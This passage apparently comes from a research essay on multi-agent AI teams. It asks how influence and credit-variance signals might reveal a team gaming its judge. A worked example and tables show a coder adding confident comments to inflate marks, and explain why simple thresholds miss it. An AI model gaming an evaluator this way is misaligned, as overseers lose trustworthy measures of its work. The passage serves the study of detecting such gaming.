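Both warning signs can appear together in an honest team, as they did on the 150 questions that Chen and colleagues used to measure the effect of deleting an agent. The team was untrained, and an exact checker marked its answers. In the half of the decisions where the message influenced the final answer most, 23 of the 75 decisions had alternatives with identical estimated values. Almost all decisions with identical values came from problems that the team either always solved or always failed. Since the answers in this half varied with the message, many of the 23 probably came from hard problems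 on which the team gave several different wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues give no threshold for either signal and no trial on a team known to be gaming its evaluator.

### How the signals change as a trick spreads

Suppose that in such a trial the coder adds a confident comment exactly when the plan asks for one, and the comment raises the judge's mark from 0.5 to 0.8. The program compares four plans, with enough reruns to remove the noise, and influence depends only on whether the reply contains the comment.

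| Plans that ask for the comment | Average mark | Influence | Variance of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.040 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.053 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.040 |
| 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A test for high influence would flag the team only while the trick is spreading. Once every plan asks for the comment, influence and variance both return to their starting values, so a test for low variance would flag the team both then and before it had learned the trick. A genuinely useful habit that raised the mark by the same amount would produce the same table.

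The hardest case for a designer is a group in which all four alternatives score 1.0. Every credit is then zero, so the credits contain no information about the cause. The task may be easy, the coder may be ignoring the plans, or all four plans may share a useful step that the planner has learned or use the same loophole.

Influence can help to identify plans that nobody reads, because the influence of an unread plan should be close to zero apart from sampling error. High influence rules out this explanation but not the others. Influence can also be low when plans are read, because four plans with nearly the same content would get nearly the same replies.

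Replacing the four plans with plans from the untrained planner narrows things further.

| Explanation | Judge's mark with the untrained planner's plans | Tests the team did not train on |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Still 1.0 | Pass |
| Coder ignores the plans | Still 1.0 | Depends on the coder |
| Useful step in all four plans | Lower | Pass |
| Loophole in all four plans | Lower | Fail |

Only the last column distinguishes the useful step from the loophole, and it requires the second score that these methods were meant to make unnecessary.

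How the two signals change over time may be more useful than any fixed threshold. If influence and variance both rise and then fall while the average mark climbs, the team has probably learned a new behaviour during that period. Designers could then compare plans from before and after, and focus limited human review or held-out tests on what changed.
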